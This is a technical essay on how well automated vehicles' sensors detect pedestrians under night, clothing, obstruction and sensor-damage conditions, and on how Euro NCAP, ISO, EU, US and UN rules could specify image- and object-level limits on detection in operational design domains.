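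Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has included "robustness layers" in its ratings, each of which changes one thing about a standard test. The current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026).

| Layer | Change to the standard test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person takes over from the driving robot seconds before the impact | Track test |
| Target's speed, acceleration or starting position | For example, a pedestrian moves 3 km/h faster | Track test |
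| Target's heading | The target turns by 10 or 20 degrees | Track test |
| Night | Daytime tests take place at 1 lux | Field data, with a track test on request |
| Headlamp glare | A stationary car in the next lane shines its headlamps | Field data, with a track test on request |
| Clutter | Signs, bins, vehicles or bystanders surround the target | Field data, with a track test on request |
| Obstruction | The objects that hide the target have a different layout | Field data, with a track test on request |
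| Type or appearance | For example, a van replaces a car, or the target has another colour | Field data only |
| Weather and dirt | Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | Field data only |
| Low sun | The sun dazzles the camera | Field data only |

The layers that every laboratory checks on a track mostly concern motion. The layers closest to image-level and object-level descriptors, such as lighting, appearance and obstruction, are normally assessed using evidence from the manufacturer.

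The pass mark also varies with the test condition. When the target is turned, most cars must do at least as well as in the standard test, but at 1 lux they only have to avoid the worst result band. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h can therefore hit it at up to 30 km/h in the dark and still pass.

Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, used crash records to find realistic clutter and obstructions. Something obstructed the view in 41 per cent of a German sample of 1,017 crashes with pedestrians crossing the road, and the share in Swedish insurance records was 37 per cent. These figures justify testing with obstructions, but they don't show how often pedestrians are obstructed in ordinary traffic. They also count an obstruction only as present or absent, whereas the occlusion ratio of a child who runs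 out between parked cars falls from 1 to 0 in a second or so.

### Three short clips

For the layers that rest on field data, Euro NCAP asks manufacturers in its *Field Data Template* (2026) for at least three video clips per layer and type of road user. Each clip lasts 3 to 5 seconds and shows the system classifying, for instance, a pedestrian in rain. The template also has optional fields for the detection rate and the false alarm rate, for which Euro NCAP sets no minimum values.

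Three successful clips provide almost no information about a system's miss rate, because a system that detected only one pedestrian in ten would yield three successes from about thirty recordings. Euro NCAP says it aims only to judge whether the manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to validate the system. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is not fully independent for these layers and call the arrangement transitional.

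The template describes the manufacturer's data almost entirely by scene-level attributes, namely the percentages recorded on urban roads or motorways, by day or night, under clear or cloudy skies, and on dry, wet or snowy roads. It has no entries for falling rain or fog, although both belong to the weather layer, or for the distance, size or occlusion of the road users.

The financial incentive to do better is probably small. Together, the layers account for about 10 per cent of the score in the tests that use them. For an adult crossing from the near side, by day and by night, they are worth 0.125 of the 5 points available for crossing pedestrians. Euro NCAP divides this equally among the layers that apply, so each of ten layers would be worth 0.0125 points.

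### One camera and one radar

In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how several of these changes affect the sensors themselves. They fitted a saloon with a production radar and a production camera that included its own recognition software. They drove it towards a dummy car while satellite receivers measured both cars' positions to within 2 centimetres.

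For each sensor reading, a program compared the true position with the nearest object the sensor reported. It counted a detection if the two were no further apart than 5 metres or 15 per cent of the true distance, whichever was larger. At 100 metres, the sensor could be wrong by 15 metres and still score a detection. This is much looser than the 2-metre rule Kuznietsov and colleagues used, so moderate errors in distance did not count as misses.

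Even with this leeway, darkness sharply reduced the camera's detection rate and made its estimates of distance and speed less accurate. Production cameras normally adjust their own gain. In the raw-image experiments by Pais and colleagues, gain adjustment removed most of the effect of darkness, but it was evidently not enough here. Part of the reason may be that headlamps light distant objects poorly. A car 100 metres away receives about a quarter of the headlamp light it would receive at 50 metres in the same beam, and the "1 lux" figure does not capture this difference because it describes the surroundings rather than the light on the target.

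Turning the target reduced the camera's detection rate at 100 to 150 metres and increased its distance errors closer in. Size in pixels cannot explain this. Seen from directly behind, a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.3 metres long has an apparent width of 1.8 metres. After a turn of 20 degrees, its apparent width is

1.8 × cos 20° + 4.3 × sin 20° = 3.2 metres

The turned car covers more pixels at the same distance, yet the camera detected it less often, perhaps because its software was trained mostly on cars seen directly from behind. Ponn and colleagues similarly found lower recall for road users seen from the side, so viewing angle should be one of the object-level descriptors.

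The radar's measurements changed little in any of the tests, as one would expect from a sensor that emits its own signal. The largest change was an error in the sideways position of the turned car. Clutter had no significant effect on the camera and only a slight effect on the radar.

Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying better sensors. That seems optimistic for pedestrians. The group tested only dummy cars, and a person reflects far less radar power than a car, so the radar may not make up for a camera that performs poorly in the dark. The group also tested only one sensor of each kind, so the results can't show how much production cameras differ.

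They left out the appearance layer because sensor software learns to recognise real people and vehicles, while a track test uses artificial ones with carefully specified shapes and reflective properties. If a tester changes the colour or clothing of a dummy and the sensor stops recognising it, the sensor might still recognise a real person in the same clothes.

### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, varied the clothing on a pedestrian dummy in nighttime tests of automatic emergency braking. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) covers three small SUVs from the 2023 model year: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h on low beams while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side.

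The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Strips at the joints help human drivers because they show the movement of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey tested each outfit without street lighting, at 10 lux, and at 20 lux, the level US guidance recommends for crossings. They also tested the black outfit with high beams.

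The cars hit the dummy in 59 per cent of the 167 runs, but the rate varied widely by car. The Subaru hit it in 2 per cent of its runs, the Honda in 84 per cent and the Mazda in 88 per cent. The following figures show the average percentage of its speed that the Mazda lost before impact, where 100 per cent means that it stopped in time.

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
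| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Honda did not slow for the reflective jacket or the strips under any lighting. With street lighting, it slowed for black and white clothes. Without street lighting, it did not slow for the dummy in black on low beams but slowed by 40 per cent on high beams. The Subaru failed to stop in only one run, which used the strips.

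Honda promised to analyse the results but called the tests "non-standard", according to Streetsblog's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025). That description fits Kidd and Spivey's concern that standard dummies encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the dummies' clothing.

They left open whether reflective strips would cause the same problem on the fluorescent clothing that road workers wear. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring organisation AAA, partly answers this question. AAA tested a 2024 Honda Accord and three 2025 cars (a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3), also at 40 km/h. The dummy wore either its standard clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material.

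During the day, the high-visibility clothing did no harm and sometimes helped. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance in one car to a complete loss of detection in another. Neither the clothing nor the label "night" is therefore enough on its own to predict the result.

In 2025, AAA also repeated a night test from 2019 in which no car had avoided the dummy. This time the cars avoided it 60 per cent of the time, though the rate varied between models. An ODD limit based on the 2019 results would have been badly out of date by 2025.

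### Contrast without a recognisable shape

These results are awkward for anyone who wants to put a minimum contrast in an ODD. A matt surface has a luminance of about

luminance = share of light reflected × illuminance ÷ π

At 20 lux, black cloth that reflects 5 per cent of the light has a luminance of 0.3 cd/m², and white cloth that reflects 80 per cent has a luminance of 5.1 cd/m². Against a background of 0.5 cd/m², the Weber contrast is about −0.4 for black clothes and +9 for white. Headlamps would change the exact values, but the white clothes should still stand out much more. Yet the Mazda slowed by 84 per cent for the dummy in black and by only about 34 per cent for the dummy in white.

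The reflective strips are a clearer case, because they stopped the Mazda from braking at all. They add very bright areas to the body, which raises its average luminance and root-mean-square contrast. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate pieces instead of a complete human form. If so, the useful descriptor is contrast along the outline of the body, which the strips hardly improve. This agrees with the study by Bayzidi and colleagues, in which edge strength at the pedestrian's boundary, but not overall contrast, passed the test for a limiting factor.

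Saturation is another possible explanation, at least for the jacket. Reflective fabric sends headlamp light back towards the car, so the torso may have appeared as a plain white patch in the image. Kidd and Spivey report no contrast measurements from the cars' cameras, so their tests can't distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, an ODD that required a Weber contrast of at least 0.5 would admit the strips and the jacket.

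Perez and colleagues warn that the dummy itself could also be at fault. The Subaru's results show that at least one production system could recognise it in all four outfits, but the Honda and the Mazda might have reacted differently to a real person. Researchers could check this safely by having people in the same clothes walk past a parked car and recording which objects its camera detects.

### Scratched, dirty and badly repaired sensors

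The condition of the sensor also affects the image. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Department of Transportation, examined lasting sensor damage. The researchers mounted two cameras, five radars and four lidars on one vehicle and recorded from all of them simultaneously, using satellite positioning as the reference. The vehicle weaved behind a target car and varied the distance between them, at low and higher speeds.

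The group placed panels with low, medium and high levels of damage in front of the sensors. For cameras and lidar, sandblasted acrylic imitated a pitted and scratched surface, and silicone sealant imitated tree sap. For radar, the panels carried materials such as body filler, steel-reinforced epoxy, road tar and spruce needles.

All the types of damage affected the signals. Sandblasting weakened the response of the cameras and lidars. Road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range and the number of points they returned. The sealant did less harm and could strengthen a signal, apparently because a blob of it acted as a lens.

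In some tests, measurement uncertainty fell when the group added damage. Stowe and colleagues think the damage removed weak signals and left only those from the most prominent parts of the target. An engineer who checked only the accuracy of the remaining measurements could conclude that scratches had improved the sensor.

The study supports image-level descriptors in one respect. A scratched cover can reduce the detail in an image on a clear, dry day, when no scene-level attribute has changed. But the three severity levels refer to how the panels were prepared, so "medium" scratches and "medium" sealant may not remove the same amount of detail. Measuring the modulation transfer function through each optical panel would put the scratches and sealant on a common scale.

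Stowe and colleagues also tested complete driver assistance systems with damaged panels in place. Some systems switched a feature off, some performed worse and others showed no effect, depending on how they processed the signals and whether another sensor could compensate. Several manufacturers had told the group that they would disable a system if its self-check found a fault, and the braking tests were mostly consistent with this. A car that switches off its emergency braking and warns the driver would fail a braking test even though its fault monitoring worked as intended.

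### From a detection to a stop

A braking test gives one result for the sensors, the recognition software and the control software together. Suppose a car at 40 km/h detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead and can brake at 9 m/s². If braking starts half a second after detection, the car stops with more than 2 metres to spare. If it starts after a full second, the car hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h, having lost 34 per cent of its speed. The Mazda's average speed reduction for white clothing was about the same, so its camera may have detected the dummy in white every time and the software may have started braking too late.

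Early results disagree about whether perception or control matters more. Palao and colleagues found that changes in the target's motion generally reduced performance more often than changes aimed at perception, though they consider it too early for firm conclusions. *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, Vinnova's summary of a Swedish project that contributed pedestrian scenarios to the new protocol, reports that the surroundings had the greatest impact in those scenarios. The division into perception and control is also imperfect, because the target's heading, which Euro NCAP counts as a control layer, impaired the camera in tests by Perez and colleagues.

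Palao and colleagues argue that a car buyer has little reason to care which component failed. But an engineer setting an ODD limit needs to know which one, because requiring a minimum contrast will not correct a slow braking decision.

Track tests are also limited by their small number of runs. Euro NCAP usually makes three randomly chosen checks in the standard range of a scenario, with one robustness layer. If a car passes all three and the checks are equally difficult, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Kidd and Spivey averaged just over two runs per car and condition. Their finding that the Honda never responded to reflective clothing is fairly secure because it held across two outfits, three light levels and both directions. The Mazda's jump from 31 to 84 per cent between 10 and 20 lux comes from too few runs to support a lighting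 limit.

Laboratories could learn more from each run by recording the objects that the sensors report as well as the car's speed. A 10-second approach at 20 readings a second gives 200 readings over a range of distances. These would show when the car first detected the pedestrian dummy and how much later it braked, but they are not 200 independent tests, because they all show the same dummy in the same light.

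## What standards and regulators require

A carmaker may know from its own tests how small, dim or well hidden a pedestrian can be before its detector fails. Standards and regulations determine whether it must document those limits and who can read them. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The main ODD standard for cars allows developers to add image-level and object-level descriptors but doesn't require any. European and American regulations contain a few object-level conditions, in quantities measurable at the roadside, such as light in lux or how long a pedestrian has been in view.

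### Standards for writing an ODD

ISO 34503 has no headings for contrast, blur, size in the image or occlusion. Its nearest entries are about the road. It suggests that lane markings can be clear, blurred, temporary or absent, and lets whoever writes the ODD define the quality of signs.

Developers may add attributes, but they must put each one in the right place in the tree, justify it, avoid conflicts with existing attributes and supply an objective measurement. Pixel height is easy to measure objectively, but its place in the tree is less obvious because it depends on both the pedestrian, a dynamic element, and the camera, a part of the car. An annex on "operational design conditions" extends the ODD to internal aspects of the vehicle and would suit pixel height better, but the annex is only advisory.

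ISO also requires developers to define attributes so that the vehicle can detect whether it is still within them. The vehicle can measure the brightness of a frame, but it cannot measure a pedestrian's occlusion ratio when the detector misses that pedestrian. This difficulty is not new, since an ODD that excludes horse riders already relies on a detector that recognises horses.

ISO lists the first edition of its standard, from August 2023, as the published version. The standard doesn't cover test procedures or monitoring requirements, so a developer who adds contrast as a descriptor also has to choose a formula for it. Like the ISO standard, SAE's J3259 project is meant to classify driving conditions.

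ASAM, an association that standardises software tools for car development, describes a language called OpenODD in a concept paper. A computer could use it to check whether a test scenario or a recording lies inside an ODD. The attributes come from an outside list, so the language can accommodate image measurements if the list contains them. The concept also allows links to functions written in Python or C, and one of these could calculate the contrast of every labelled pedestrian in a recording. (Its table of units covers distance, speed, mass and slope but not pixels.)

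An OpenODD description must place every attribute value either inside or outside the domain, so its limits are hard boundaries like those of a decision tree. ASAM also measures an ODD's completeness against the chosen list of attributes, so an ODD that omits occlusion still counts as complete if the list omits it too.

### Standards for safety analysis

Image and object descriptors fit more naturally into safety analysis, where developers look for causes of failure. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when software misinterprets a camera image. Developers have to identify "triggering conditions", the circumstances that set off such failures. They could describe one as low sun behind a pedestrian or as the resulting low contrast.

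ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard for choosing test scenarios, builds on this. It defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, meaning anything that makes harm more likely or more severe. This definition covers both fog and a half-hidden cyclist. An annex on perception scenarios fills 21 pages, compared with six for traffic scenarios and four for vehicle control.

All three annexes are informative (advisory), so a company can conform to the standard without testing any of the perception scenarios in them. The standard also applies only to limited-access highways, where pedestrians are rare, so it does not cover a pedestrian beside a parked van on a city street.

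ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including how developers specify, collect and check their data. Under it, developers largely decide for themselves which image properties matter. IEEE 2020 (the number is not a year) defines ways to measure the image quality of automotive cameras, including noise and dynamic range. A developer who wants to set a noise limit can use the IEEE 2020 method to measure noise, but has to test the detector to find the limit.

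### Aviation as a comparison

Aviation guidance goes further in asking for image-level descriptors. Under ED-324/ARP6983, the draft behind the runway dataset, developers restate the system's ODD for the learned component. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly advises applicants to define the learned component's operating parameters and trace them to those of the whole system. Its examples include the brightness and contrast of a camera. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025.

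EASA sets no numerical limits for brightness or contrast. The applicant proposes them and must defend them to the authority. Pilots don't need to know these limits, because the ODD of the whole system can still be described by distance, angles and weather. A carmaker could likewise keep image-level limits separate from the ODD of the whole system.

### European Union law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* binds manufacturers seeking EU approval for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or route, and cars that park themselves. In 2026 the European Commission added technical rules for self-parking.

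The manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD, but the vehicle has to recognise certain conditions:

- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity, including when lights are on
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category
- geographical area, where this applies

Nearly all of these are scene-level attributes. Light intensity is the closest to an image measurement, but the Commission doesn't specify where to measure it. A light sensor on the car's roof would give one reading for both pedestrians in the earlier night scene.

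A vehicle that reaches the boundary of its ODD must come to a safe stop. This makes an occlusion limit even less practical on city streets, because a shuttle would have to stop whenever it detected a pedestrian occluded beyond the limit, even one walking safely along the pavement.

The collision rules use an object-level condition, which is whether the pedestrian is obstructed. On urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is obstructed, the vehicle only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact, so a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h can comply and still hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h.

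However, the regulation doesn't define "obstructed". The word could apply to somebody behind a lamp post that hides a fifth of the body, or to somebody who was completely hidden by a van until two seconds ago. Manufacturers may take Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance, which helps because they specify where the parked cars stand.

### From a braking rule to pixels

The Commission is more precise about road users who enter the vehicle's lane, including pedestrians who step into the road. The vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

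v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

where v is the closing speed, β is the braking deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ is the time needed to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time needed to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At 60 km/h the formula gives 1.64 seconds, which corresponds to 27 metres. The duty applies in all environmental conditions, but only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane.

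An engineer can convert this rule into object-level descriptors with the formulas for size and fog. Suppose the ODD includes daytime fog with a visibility of 100 metres, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. In 0.72 seconds the car covers 12 metres, which reduces its distance to a pedestrian from 39 metres to 27. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall grows from 43 to 62 pixels in the image, and the share of the original contrast that remains rises from 31 to 44 per cent. The law doesn't specify pixels or contrast, but for this camera and visibility it implies that the detector must recognise the pedestrian by the time these values reach 62 pixels and 44 per cent.

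The strictness of the requirement depends on what "visible" means. If it means only that nothing solid blocked the view, the detector has to cope with fog. If it means visible to the car's own camera, the requirement is easier to meet with a poor camera than with a good one. The first reading makes more sense because the rule applies in all environmental conditions, but a definition would remove the doubt.

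The Commission also requires manufacturers to control hazards that can arise even when no part has failed, including missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight. Manufacturers must have processes for dealing with worn sensors too, including those with scratched lenses.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires approval authorities to check some scenarios that are critical for detection. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the European Commission's research centre, quotes one of the regulation's examples, an "object difficult to detect". Without a measure of difficulty, one authority could choose a tyre lying on the road and another a child in grey clothes at dusk.

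### American light levels

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, applies to new cars and light trucks from September 2029 under the rule issued in May 2024. It concerns vehicles with human drivers and doesn't involve an ODD, but its pedestrian tests specify lighting and obstruction. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux, the same boundary as in Khastgir's scale, and darkness means at most 0.2 lux. In one daytime test, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars.

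The standard requires no pedestrian test between those two light levels, so it doesn't cover a street lit to 10 or 20 lux. That gap could matter, since in Kidd and Spivey's few runs the Mazda slowed much more for a dummy dressed in black at 20 lux than at 10.

The standard defines the obstruction by the position of the parked cars, which a laboratory can reproduce with a tape measure. An occlusion ratio, by contrast, changes from frame to frame and depends on the camera's position.

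### The 2026 United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Because countries belong to two different agreements, the forum adopted two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists Regulation No. 185 as covering vehicles from small automated pods to buses and lorries.

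The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, so the vote doesn't directly bind American carmakers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each country is next expected to start bringing all or part of the text into national law. A country that decides it can't must notify the forum in writing.

The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) than on fixed tests with pass marks. Japan's representative explained this in March 2026, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). A universal limit on contrast would fit poorly with this approach. But a manufacturer that must argue its vehicle is safe at night has good reason to show how its detector performs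 on small, dark pedestrians.

The ODD is still described mostly at the scene level. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, lists the operating area, roads, weather, lighting and road users among the things manufacturers must describe.

The accompanying guidance may offer a way to introduce descriptors. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposes in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that the guidance mention links between ODD attributes and between their values. For example, a manufacturer might allow 60 km/h in clear air but only 30 km/h in fog. Descriptors could justify the lower speed. The EU braking formula gives a distance of 8 metres at 30 km/h. In fog with 100-metre visibility, a pedestrian at that distance is about 216 pixels tall and keeps 79 per cent of the original contrast, compared with 62 pixels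 and 44 per cent at the distance for 60 km/h.

The guidance was still a draft in the spring, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled a restructured version for September. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to let the UN working group continue, with at least two rounds of amendments to the rules.

An amendment under discussion would include animals in the definition of "other road user". An expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed it in May 2026, and UNECE reports that some delegates wondered whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. A minimum size in centimetres would answer that question, and it would be an object-level descriptor that doesn't depend on the camera.

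China has also published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721:2026, which GlobalAutoRegs reports appeared on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the draft UN text and add more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

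| Document | Legal force and status | Image-level descriptors | Object-level descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 | Voluntary; first edition, 2023 | Developers may add them | Developers may add them, but the vehicle has to monitor them |
| ASAM OpenODD | Voluntary; concept paper | Depends on the outside list | Depends on the outside list |
| ISO 34502 | Voluntary; published 2022 | Advisory annex on perception | Advisory annex on perception |
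| EASA concept paper | Guidance, 2024 | Brightness and contrast among the examples | The applicant decides |
| European Commission, Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding; in force, amended 2026 | None, unless light intensity counts | Obstruction and time in view, in the collision rules |
| FMVSS 127 | Binding; issued 2024, applies from 2029 | None | Obstruction by parked cars |
| UNECE, Regulation No. 185 | Adopted June 2026 | Possible evidence in the safety case | Possible evidence in the safety case |

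### Objections to limits on what a detector can recognise

French officials considered object-level limits (limits on the objects that a vehicle can recognise) in some detail, but decided to leave them out. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), advisory guidance from the transport ministry, includes visibility attributes such as day and night, fog, rain, snow and low-angle light, as well as minimum fields of vision, for example at junctions.

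One reason is that such limits would reveal how well a system detects and recognises objects, which DGITM calls "probably the most sensitive data" for industrial secrecy. Another is that they would be hard to standardise, since one system might recognise a cyclist mainly by size and another mainly by speed.

The argument from secrecy is weaker for cars on sale. Kidd and Spivey discovered the Honda's trouble with reflective clothing by driving it at a dummy, and any competitor could do the same. Such tests reveal how the car behaves, though not its pixel thresholds or software details. A driverless shuttle that only its operator can run is harder for outsiders to test, so competitors and the public know less about how it behaves.

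DGITM's other main objection concerns responsibility. If the ODD excluded certain objects, a car could be highly automated for some hazards and only partly automated for others. The driver would have to know which objects were excluded and anticipate when the car might hand back control. This objection is strong for cars that rely on a driver to take over, because nobody can be expected to estimate a pedestrian's contrast in time. It matters less for driverless vehicles, where the manufacturer, operator and authority can read a technical document beforehand.

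DGITM gives an example of an optional limit, in which a system can detect objects larger than 100 centimetres by itself and objects larger than 10 centimetres with support from equipment outside the vehicle. Both figures refer to the object's real size, so they apply to any camera.

Limits in pixels would be much harder to compare between manufacturers. Suppose car A detects pedestrians as small as 60 pixels tall and its camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, while car B detects them down to 40 pixels with a focal length of 1,000. A detects a 1.7-metre pedestrian at 57 metres and B only at about 43, even though B's pixel limit is lower. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that one aim of the UN rules is to avoid fragmented national approaches. Differences like this would undermine that aim.

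Pixel limits would also be harder for an authority to enforce. A police officer can see that a shuttle is driving in snow that its ODD excludes. An investigator would need the camera recording, the exposure settings and the manufacturer's formula for contrast to show that the shuttle drove with too little contrast in the image.

The most serious objection is that manufacturers could use descriptors to exclude the conditions in which their vehicles fail from the operational design domain (ODD). EU law judges whether a vehicle is unreasonably dangerous by comparing it with human drivers in similar situations within the ODD. If a manufacturer excluded pedestrians with low contrast, collisions with people in dark clothing could drop out of the comparison. The duty to detect the edge of the ODD limits this tactic, because a vehicle that can't detect a person in dark clothing also can't detect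 that it has left its ODD. Still, an authority would be wise to refuse any ODD limit that excludes people by their appearance.

### What scene-level attributes leave open

An ODD without these descriptors has the opposite weakness, because it permits conditions in which the detector often fails and provides no way to bound the errors. Suppose an authority accepts a miss rate of up to 10 per cent for "clear urban night". The detector in the earlier invented example would pass only if far, dark pedestrians made up less than about 14 per cent of the total. The manufacturer could pass by testing on a well-lit shopping street, then run the service on a dim road at the edge of town, within the same ODD. Without information on size and light, the authority can't tell whether the test result applies to the new road.

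Even when the target is a rate of deaths or injuries, test results before approval depend on how many difficult pedestrians the manufacturer includes. The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death in ten million hours of operation. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a single vehicle about 3,400 years. Manufacturers therefore have to rely largely on simulations and selected scenarios before approval.

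Some of the information missing from scene-level attributes can be added from the route, as with DGITM's minimum field of vision. Suppose parked cars hide a crossing until a vehicle is 15 metres away. Under the EU's braking figures, a vehicle that recognised a pedestrian immediately could travel at up to 43 km/h and still stop in time. If its software needed half a second to recognise the pedestrian, the limit would be 35 km/h. A city can measure the 15 metres without knowing anything about the camera, and the manufacturer can supply the recognition time.

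This handles obstruction by fixed or parked objects better than an occlusion ratio for each pedestrian does. It can't predict a lorry that stops beside the crossing for five minutes, and it gives no information about a pedestrian's contrast.

### Descriptors in the manufacturer's evidence

A compromise would be to keep scene-level attributes in the public ODD and put the other descriptors in the manufacturer's safety evidence. EU law already has a structure for this. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that manufacturers prepare a short information document and a formal package for the authority. Manufacturers keep confidential analysis but must make it available for inspection and retain it for ten years from the end of production. The vehicle's owner receives an operating manual that states restrictions in plain terms, such as "no snow".

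For a shuttle, the process could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer publishes the roads, weather, light and speeds in which the shuttle may operate.
2. For each permitted combination, it calculates the distances at which the shuttle has to recognise a pedestrian, then converts them into ranges of pixel height, contrast and blur for its own camera.
3. It measures the miss rate across those ranges on labelled recordings and reports how many pedestrians each range contains.
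4. The authority inspects the results and chooses a few difficult cases for the test track.

In the fog example at 60 km/h, the manufacturer would need results for pedestrians from 43 to 62 pixels tall, retaining 31 to 44 per cent of their contrast. If the detector found all of 300 independently chosen pedestrians in that range, the manufacturer could claim a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the recordings contained only 12 such pedestrians, the authority would know that little evidence supported the permission to drive in fog.

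The regulation lets authorities assess a manufacturer's validation by analysing how well the tests cover different conditions and by setting minimum coverage for various metrics. Those metrics could include pixel height and contrast, so authorities would not need a new law to ask for coverage of them. The manufacturer's analysis must also cover situations in which the vehicle fails to understand its surroundings, and descriptors are a practical way to identify these situations.

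The main weakness of this arrangement is its reliance on the authority's skill. The regulation calls for spot checks, and the guidance on it is voluntary, so one national authority might ask for miss rates broken down by contrast level while another accepts a paragraph about night driving. The analysis is confidential, so researchers and city councils can't inspect it. Moving the descriptors into the evidence could therefore mean that nobody outside the company examines them.

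Publishing some of the results in roadside terms would reduce this problem. A manufacturer could state, for instance, that its shuttle recognises 99 per cent of adults in dark clothing at 27 metres on an unlit road with its headlamps dipped. A council could compare that figure with another manufacturer's, and a laboratory could check it. This would reveal the shuttle's performance but not the camera's focal length, the pixel threshold or the network's design. For ordinary cars, Euro NCAP could add such figures to its field data template.

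Manufacturers would need to renew the evidence regularly, since retraining a detector can change its limits. EU law requires them to identify the approved software version, so an authority can tell which version a set of measurements belongs to. After an update, the manufacturer would have to measure the miss rates again, but the public ODD could stay the same if the new results still supported it.
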